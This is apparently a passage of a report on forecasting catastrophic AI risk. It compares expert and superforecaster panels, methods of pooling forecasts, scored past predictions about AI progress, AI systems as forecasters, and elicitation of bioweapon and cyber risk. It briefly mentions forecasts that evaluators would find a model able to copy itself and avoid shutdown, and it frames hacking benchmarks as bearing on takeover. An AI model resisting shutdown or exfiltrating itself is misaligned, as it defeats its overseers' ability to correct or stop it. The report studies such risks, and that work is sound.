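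The 24 figures can't be combined into a total risk either, because the categories overlap. An AI-designed pathogen, for example, could belong to several of them. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance over five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but that calculation assumes the risks are independent.

The Forecasting Research Institute put related questions to its expert panel between May 19 and June 10, 2026. According to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave a slightly higher chance, 70%.

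Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031. For experts, that implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25). The Delphi panel gave higher probabilities, by 2030, to at least two of its 24 risks: dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and a race between developers or states (16.6%). It did so even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Its definition was broader in other ways, so the answers don't strictly conflict, but the comparison shows how much the choice of panel and wording can affect the estimates.

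The institute also asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years. It asked for one answer assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
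| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The two figures for 2100 are close to what superforecasters (2.13%) and AI experts (12%) said in 2022. A disagreement about the speed of progress could therefore produce a gap of that size even if forecasters agreed on how dangerous fast progress would be, but it couldn't produce the much larger gap between the two camps of 2023.

### What an average hides

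The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while averaging the log odds, or equivalently taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives 1.7%. Choosing either formula favours one group, perhaps without the analyst noticing, because 10% falls within the range of the concerned group's answers (2.4% to 55%) and 1.7% within the sceptics' (up to 2%).

Recruitment has a similar effect, because it can change the average forecast without any change in AI itself. If three-quarters of a panel held the concerned group's median forecast and the rest held the sceptical group's, the ordinary average would be 15%, compared with 5% if the proportions were reversed.

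The ordinary average has a clear meaning if one camp is right and each is equally likely to be. Even then, the two camps' forecasts are worth reporting separately, because evidence can shift the balance between them, and a board given only the 10% average couldn't work out how the risk would change. The concerned camp gave a 25% chance that evaluators would find a model able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, while the sceptics gave 1%. If evaluators find such a model by then, the odds that the concerned camp is right rise from even to 25 to 1, a probability of 96%, and the combined risk rises to about 24%. If they don't, that probability falls only to 43%, and the combined risk stays near 10%.

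The calculation is based on the assumption that whichever camp forecasts 2030 better also understands 2100 better. The institute treats that as an open question, so shifting the weights by less than the calculated amount would be prudent.

### When to pool and when not to

Pooling forecasts works well when experts understand the question in the same way, their answers form a single cluster and their errors are at least partly independent. Forecasts of how many of 40 research projects a model will complete usually meet these conditions. Combining them cancels some of the errors and loses little information.

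If forecasters still form two clusters after a long exchange of arguments, the report should describe each camp separately. For each camp, the analyst can give the median and range of its estimates, its main reasons and the events that would change its estimate. The number of people in each camp should go in a note on recruitment rather than in the headline. If a decision would be the same under both estimates, the analyst can say so and stop there. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity were both "too damn high" and so called for the same policy.

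When the camps' forecasts would lead to different decisions, asking a narrower question may help. Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for the smaller AI disaster. The median forecast in each group was also a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such questions resolve soon and bear on the dispute about how people will respond, but they need careful wording. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting a first public release because the models were already public.

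Broadening the question can also bring the two sides closer, but the resulting agreement is less useful. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. This suggests the dispute is largely about timing, but it does little to help a company decide whether to release a model next month.

### The case against using the numbers

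Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of existential risk from AI. Nothing like AI causing extinction has happened before, so an estimate can't rest on past cases. Estimates for asteroid impacts rest partly on theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. The estimates for AI are therefore guesses, and they differ by orders of magnitude. A government that restricts openly available models, for example, places real burdens on people and owes them a justification they could reasonably accept.

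In their view, a forecaster's record doesn't make the guess reliable. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. That person could be overestimating some risks ten-thousandfold. Yet if the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score. The error worsens the score by only about 0.0000003 points per forecast on average, so luck can easily hide it.

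They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and some scoring rules penalize a forecast of "almost never" far more than a forecast of "1%" if the event happens.

The argument about track records is weaker than the figure of a trillion questions makes it seem. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough to tell which forecaster is better. A forecasting platform could run such a test. It would show who is good at judging rare events in general, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that AI extinction is too unlike the other events for that skill to carry over.

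Another reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to state a number, because leaving a technology alone also makes sense only if the risk is low enough. Even the median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% would mean about 10 million expected deaths among 8 billion people. But the lowest sceptical estimate, one in a million, would mean about 8,000, and neither the tournament nor the collaboration shows which estimate is closer to the truth. This reply supports taking the risk seriously more than it supports any particular number.

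Selection could also bias the sceptics. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolve within two years, a period in which assuming slow change usually produces accurate forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about treating "3%" or "20%" as a measured risk. Their argument is much weaker against forecasts of test results, which can later be checked, and against comparisons between one expert's estimates. If an expert's estimates are all ten times too high, the fivefold difference between the estimates for slow and rapid progress is still correct. They also limit their objection to public policy and accept that such forecasts may help companies make private decisions.

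### Uncertainty without probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes still asking forecasters for probabilities, but also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn treats whatever neither answer covers as ignorance.

He illustrates this with a die. Someone has seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. One side in six is known to have a star, so what he calls the Belief in a star is 1/6. Two sides are known to be blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who goes by the visible sides would put the probability at 1/3. All three numbers are reasonable, but they measure slightly different things.

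An expert's view then becomes three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N). Lohn shows that the two camps of 2023 could hold the same Belief even though their starting estimates, which he rounds to 0.1% and 25%, were 250 times apart:

| | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
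|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 25% |

In this version, the camps agree that there is very little evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how much there is against it. Nobody asked the participants whether they held these views, and Lohn thinks their actual arguments point to different Beliefs. But the example shows a distinction that the 2023 project didn't measure. A concerned expert might say 25% because the evidence is strong or because hardly anything is known, and each reason calls for a different response.

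Combining these triplets is harder. Lohn separates experts who bring independent evidence from experts who read the same evidence differently. For independent experts, Dempster's rule, a standard method, multiplies their certainties and rescales the result. If two experts give estimates of 20% and 0.12% with no ignorance, the combined estimate is 0.03%, lower than either estimate, because the rule treats both experts as having separate evidence against catastrophe. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict between them as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.02% and a Plausibility of 20%. AI forecasters mostly read the same papers, so neither rule suits them well. For shared evidence, Lohn recommends a form of logarithmic pooling, which behaves more like an average.

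He concedes that the methods can give paradoxical results and that experts would still be trying "to quantify the unknowable". A board told that a catastrophe has a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85% must also decide how cautious to be about the gap between those figures. The two extra questions are worth asking even if nobody does the arithmetic, because they add only a few minutes to an interview and the answers show whether more research could narrow the disagreement.

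## Checking the record of past predictions

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100, but many shorter-range predictions about AI can now be checked. Forecasters mostly underestimated the pace of change, especially in mathematics and revenue. Some prominent predictions greatly overestimated it, though, so an analyst can't simply move every forecast earlier.

### The 2022 tournament, scored

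By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. Some were about the best AI scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the year AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group of forecasters had assigned to the actual outcomes.

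| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four questions were independent, the superforecasters' beliefs would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results, and the experts' beliefs about 1 in 500, so the results would favour the experts by a factor of 65. But all four results depended largely on how fast language models improved, so it is safer to count them as close to a single piece of evidence. On any one question, the experts' probability was only two to four times the superforecasters'.

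The two groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The result therefore supports checking forecasts against a trend line more than it supports replacing the forecasters.

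The forecasters were too optimistic about some climate technologies, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.6 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

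Short-run accuracy scores from this tournament don't help decide between people who are sceptical about AI risk and people who are worried, because the correlations between those scores and views on long-term risks were all close to zero. The next set of questions resolves in 2030 and includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

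*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier experiment in which superforecasters also underestimated AI progress. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from several groups. His own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, were the best calibrated. The superforecasters' estimates fell furthest short of the actual scores, and they were still too low in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had become better calibrated. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) suggests that forecasters who habitually expect slow change may do well on short-term questions but be misled on longer-term ones.

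### The survey of 2025

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI helped score the predictions. Most respondents followed AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

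The last column of this table shows actual progress divided by the progress the median respondent forecast, so 1 means the forecast was exactly right and 2 means there was twice as much progress as forecast. Progress is the change in log odds for percentages, because each percentage point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. It is the change in the logarithm for revenue and the plain difference for RE-Bench.

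| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result | Progress made ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.7 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
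| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.5 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.2 |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive because some respondents had already seen OpenAI's o3 score 24% on the benchmark. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score was already higher than the median prediction for the end of 2025 among people who responded before the announcement. Those who responded afterward raised the median.

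Cybench, the benchmark here that bears most directly on takeover, was also the one respondents predicted least accurately. Judging from the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI thinks some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny that would follow. Those respondents may have been wrong about what companies would publish rather than about what the technology could do, and we can't tell which from a single predicted score.

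The revenue forecasts were too low partly because they started from an outdated figure. The three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, not $4.7 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue only to double or triple, when it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, they would have forecast at most $19.2 billion.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the others, but they were no more accurate. A few individuals did stand out, including Ajeya Cotra, who ranked third of the 421 respondents. Cotra concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic had crossed its acceleration threshold. Her ranking is only a modest reason to give her judgment extra weight, because it comes from one contest covering one year.

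### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest also asked the same respondents whether OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models would go up during 2025. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, and respondents forecast each rating separately. These forecasts are the closest thing in this record to threshold forecasts.

| Risk area | Change in rating | Median probability | Result |
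|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The three median forecasts that resolved have an average Brier score of 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. These results give no evidence that the respondents had forecasting skill, but three outcomes are too few to show that they lacked it.

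The worst prediction error involved "high", the most serious rating. A model could reach it by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or by giving people with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to produce anything novel. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but it also thinks that GPT-5.2 qualified for the rating by helping non-experts. Superforecasters and biologists made a similar mistake in a separate study of biological risk. A threshold that can be met in two ways is easier to reach than either condition alone, so experts should estimate the chance of meeting each condition before they estimate the chance of meeting at least one.

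The answers to these questions also depended on a company's decisions. A developer can delay a rating, raise it as a precaution or, as with persuasion, abolish it. A question about a threshold therefore needs a rule for what happens if the developer rewrites its policy.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month to record what they believe about AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Most of the panel's questions can't be scored yet, but its early benchmark forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress.

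The panel's median expert had predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) would be 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. A reader of the report pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three of the 15, though no single model had solved more than one. AI capability therefore rose less than the best score did, but the forecast was still five years too late.

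Benjamin Todd, a writer on the panel, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he puts the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 at 53%. He had predicted faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% by September 2026.

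The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons show where some of the error comes from. When the survey began on April 20, 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a horizon of 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would reach 8 hours, and the median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

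Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling every seven months, which was METR's original estimate, though horizons had since been doubling roughly every four months. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in the middle of 2030 would mean doubling about every three years. These medians come from separate questions, so few experts may have held both views, and some may have had good reasons to expect a sharp slowdown. An analyst who calculates the implied growth rate during the session can ask the experts for their reasons.

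Superforecasters predicted slower AI progress than experts did in 2022, but faster progress on this question. Over nine months, they also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. It would be a mistake to assume from their 2022 forecasts that they still expect slower progress than experts.

### A famous problem in mathematics

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The community that maintains Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, certified the result the next day.

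Several groups had forecast something like this. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports its panel's answers. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has forecasts from 17 people. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) gives the views that leading human and AI forecasters held a few months before the proof.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast |
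|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
| Metaculus users | From October 2024 | Median of December 2035 |
| Experts on the panel | August to September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Leading human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% by the end of 2026 |

These questions had different conditions. The Metaculus question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided the approach, so his proof may never count there. The panel's question also covers cases in which AI substantially assists, which fits his proof much better. But some of the experts who gave low answers pointed out that the institute can't award a prize until at least two years after publication. They considered the early dates almost impossible however good AI became, so their answers partly reflect the prize rules.

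Some of the low answers also relied on a base rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, there was about a 9% chance that anyone would solve another between the survey and the end of 2027. The median expert's 10% was therefore hardly higher than the chance expected if AI made no difference. Reporting only the median would have hidden the quarter of experts who gave at least even odds for 2030. Many of the more confident forecasters cited the recent gold medals at the Olympiad and progress on FrontierMath.

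One event doesn't show that a 5% forecast was unreasonable, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. The stronger evidence is that forecasters of every type were too low on this question, as they had been on the Olympiad and FrontierMath. Todd had put the chance by December 2027 at 7%, because he thought there might be a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights.

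### Predictions that ran too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent public predictions. By September 4, it had settled five and marked four of them as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021;
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025;
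- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, so four misses out of five doesn't represent how often AI's leading figures are wrong. Its hit-or-miss scoring also doesn't show whether a prediction was months or decades too early. Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

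Vague predictions also leave a lot to the grader's judgment. Altman's prediction counts as a miss in the ledger. But *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that AI systems would function more like employees in 2025, and its own team graded that prediction "fairly accurate."

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The median often falls later than the most likely year when a forecaster thinks an event could be long delayed but can't happen much sooner. Anyone who treats the scenario as a median forecast will judge it too harshly.

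*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to about 75% in July 2026. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would be 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

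They graded their own work, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. Their grading choices affected the results a good deal. They averaged by category, and giving every prediction equal weight would have raised the February figure from about 65% to 75%. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace if compared with the curve they had intended to publish, or 0.66 times if compared with the one they published by mistake.

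If events move at a fraction of the predicted pace, the adjusted wait is the predicted wait divided by that fraction. The start of 2027 came about 21 months after the scenario was published, and the end about 33 months after. At 65% of the predicted pace, those waits become 32 and 51 months, which moves the events predicted for 2027 to between December 2027 and July 2029. At 75%, they fall between August 2027 and December 2028.

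This assumes a constant pace, which may not hold. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's November finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before to calculate that AI was speeding up research more than the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted for that date. By this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of the scenario. If this is right, *AI 2027* was too slow in one important respect, though it had looked too fast for a year and a half.

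Kokotajlo's changing dates show how sensitive such forecasts are to recent news. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August he gave a 50% chance that AI would replace even the best human researchers before 2029, and by November he and his colleagues thought this would probably happen in 2027. Forecasters are right to revise on good evidence, but a developer planning safeguards should expect further revisions of a year or more.

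### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are now about as good at forecasting ordinary events as the best people. The main evidence comes from a benchmark called ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. Software generates the benchmark's "dataset" questions from series such as share prices, and the "market" questions come from prediction platforms. Cassi AI's system was the first to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

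In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute extrapolated the improvement in Brier scores and predicted parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. AI systems reached parity about four months early, well within the interval.

The comparison is open to doubt, partly because the superforecasters last gave answers in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of later questions. *The copier line* examines market questions, on which a system may see the current market price before it answers. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than repeating the price would have, and none did reliably better once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the questions resolved so far favour short-term topics with plenty of data. Good Judgment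 sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also thinks AI may have an advantage on dataset questions.

Results from a separate contest support the same conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

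Forecasting skill doesn't yet extend to the questions that matter most for takeover. Alexander reports that the best AI and human forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In a test he describes from about a year before he wrote, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash would be if a given party won an election. Estimating takeover risk mostly means answering conditional questions like these. Experts Alexander spoke to expected AI forecasting to improve gradually and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

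For now, an analyst could use AI forecasters to cheaply answer hundreds of short-term questions on topics such as chip supply or security incidents. Their agreement with a human panel about AI progress adds little evidence, because both have been making the same mistake.

### Using the record

The table shows how each type of forecaster has done on AI progress.

| Forecasters | Result | Direction of error |
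|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 9.7% average probability for four outcomes that occurred | Too slow |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 24.6% for the same outcomes | Too slow |
| AI researchers, 2024 | About 2054 for a result of 2026 | Far too slow |
| Respondents to AI Digest, 2025 | 0.7 to 1.9 times the forecast progress on five benchmarks | Mixed |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | About 75% of the predicted pace by July 2026 | Too fast |
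| Company leaders | Six months became six to 18 | Slightly too fast |

Past errors give a rough correction for new predictions. If a chief executive says that within a year a model will be able to run a research project alone, Todd's rule changes that to one to three years. He derived the rule from much shorter predictions, so the true range may be wider. If a panel like AI Digest's predicts two years, dividing by 1.1, the middle ratio for its five benchmarks, only shortens that to 22 months. The spread of the ratios matters much more, because dividing by 1.9 and by 0.7 gives a range of about 13 to 34 months. Five results from a single year probably understate how wrong such a panel can be.

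A correction for past forecasting errors has to match the forecasters and the type of question, and it goes out of date. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. If an analyst shifts forecasts toward faster progress when the forecaster has already adjusted, the corrected forecasts will predict progress that is too fast.

Comparing a forecast with a trend line is easy, but the line depends on its starting point and scale. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise by nine months gives 67% in a straight line and 89% in log odds, which is much closer to the 94% that models reached. But starting from o3's 24% at the end of 2024 gives only about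 55% on either scale. It is better to draw several plausible lines and ask the panel to explain any forecast outside their range.

Forecasters who are wrong about benchmarks may still be right about harm. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, even though many of them badly underestimated progress in mathematics. AI Digest's respondents underestimated hacking scores and overestimated public concern.

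Correcting for capability would hardly change the risk estimates of the sceptics in the 2023 project on AI risk. They already gave a 90% chance of very capable AI by 2100, but only a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe. If all of that risk depends on AI becoming very capable, raising the 90% to 100% would raise the risk only to 0.13%. Faster progress could also leave less time to prepare defences, which would raise the chance that very capable AI leads to catastrophe. Benchmark scores don't measure this effect, so the analyst has to ask the sceptics about it directly.

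## Combining the evidence into one estimate

An analyst may have benchmark scores, a record of failed red-team attempts, a staff survey and a panel's forecasts about one model, none of them decisive. The four main ways to turn this evidence into a single probability differ in how much of the combining experts do in their heads.

| Method | What the experts estimate | What combines the parts | Main weakness |
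|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgment | The probability itself, after reading all the evidence | Each expert's own reasoning | Nobody can see how much weight each item received |
| Conditional elicitation | The probability if a stated test result occurs | The analyst reads off the answer when the result arrives | Experts may misjudge what the result would mean |
| Scenario model | Each step on the way to harm | Multiplication and simulation | It leaves out routes and reactions that nobody modelled |
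| Bayesian network | How probable each item of evidence is under each possibility | Bayes' rule | It needs many probabilities, including how the items depend on one another |

Direct judgment is the quickest way to combine the evidence, and it can include evidence that doesn't fit a formula, such as an engineer's account of watching a model fail. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer used it for Mythos Preview. But when a new result arrives, nobody can say how far the estimate should move without asking the experts again.

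Direct judgment is easier to check if the analyst gives experts the evidence in stages. Suppose an expert raises their probability that a model is above the threshold from 5% to 10% after seeing the benchmark scores. The odds have moved from 1 to 19 to 1 to 9, so the expert has treated the scores as about twice as probable if the model is above the threshold as if it is below (19 ÷ 9 = 2.1). If a colleague's answers imply a ratio of 20, the two can discuss the benchmark scores specifically. The analyst should vary the order of evidence between experts, in case they give too much weight to whatever they read first.

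### Conditional elicitation

In conditional elicitation, experts say in advance what they would believe if a particular result came in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the largest example, a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. For each of 13 abilities, they then estimated what that chance would be if AI models turned out to have it.

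The median expert's initial estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Some other abilities raised the estimate by similar amounts, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

Most experts expected these abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. OpenAI's o3 matched the top team of virologists in April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also gained a second listed ability, answering long questions about how to create biological threats.

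The experts had already said how such a result would change their estimates, so a reader could replace 0.3% with 1.5% without another survey. But an expert who thinks a result is five years away probably imagines it coming from a model that is also impressive in many other ways. When the result comes early, AI may be more dangerous than the expert thought, or the test may have been easier. An expert who thinks the test was easier has good reason not to raise the estimate all the way to 1.5%.

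The increases also can't be multiplied together. If two abilities each raise the risk fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, having both doesn't raise it 25-fold to 7.5%, because a model that has one is likely to have the other, and the experts presumably allowed for that in each answer. To estimate the effect of having both, researchers have to ask experts about the two abilities together.

The arithmetic that limited the sceptics' answers in 2023 can also check whether an expert's estimates are consistent. If an expert's estimate is 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the ability, the expert can consistently think the ability is at most 20% likely by the date in question. If the same expert says elsewhere that the ability is 50% likely by then, at least one of the three numbers has to change.

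Experts in the study answered the same kind of question about safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A company can use a pair of estimates like this to judge a safeguard, even if both are off by the same factor.

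In a later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI models would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Superforecasters came closest, at 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 40%.

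The surprise had little effect on estimates of epidemic risk. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them, and the median went from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change roughly fits what they said about other possible results. Their median estimate would be 0.3% if a repeat of the trial found that 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. A tenfold rise in laboratory success would thus raise the estimated risk only about fourfold, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

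The last of those figures is also close to the 1.25% that the first study's experts gave for half of non-experts making influenza. The definitions differ slightly, and two panels can share a mistake, but the agreement suggests that such answers don't depend entirely on who is on the panel.

### SaferAI's six steps

Conditional elicitation leaves everything between the test result and the harm to the expert. A scenario model spells it out. The method that Murray and colleagues developed at SaferAI has six steps, which they have tried out mainly on cyberattacks:

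1. Choose the scenarios. Standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack produce 560 combinations. The modellers keep a small set that history and common sense support, and add some that only AI would make possible.
2. Build a model of each scenario from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
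3. Estimate all of these without AI, using crime statistics and past cases. This is the baseline.
4. Choose an indicator of AI ability for each quantity. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, because red-team tests and uplift trials cost more and go out of date with each new model.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could do benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
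6. Combine the answers into a distribution of yearly damage.

The modellers tested whether expert review of the third step caught mistakes by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The test was small, with only one reviewer, but few elicitation studies include a similar check.

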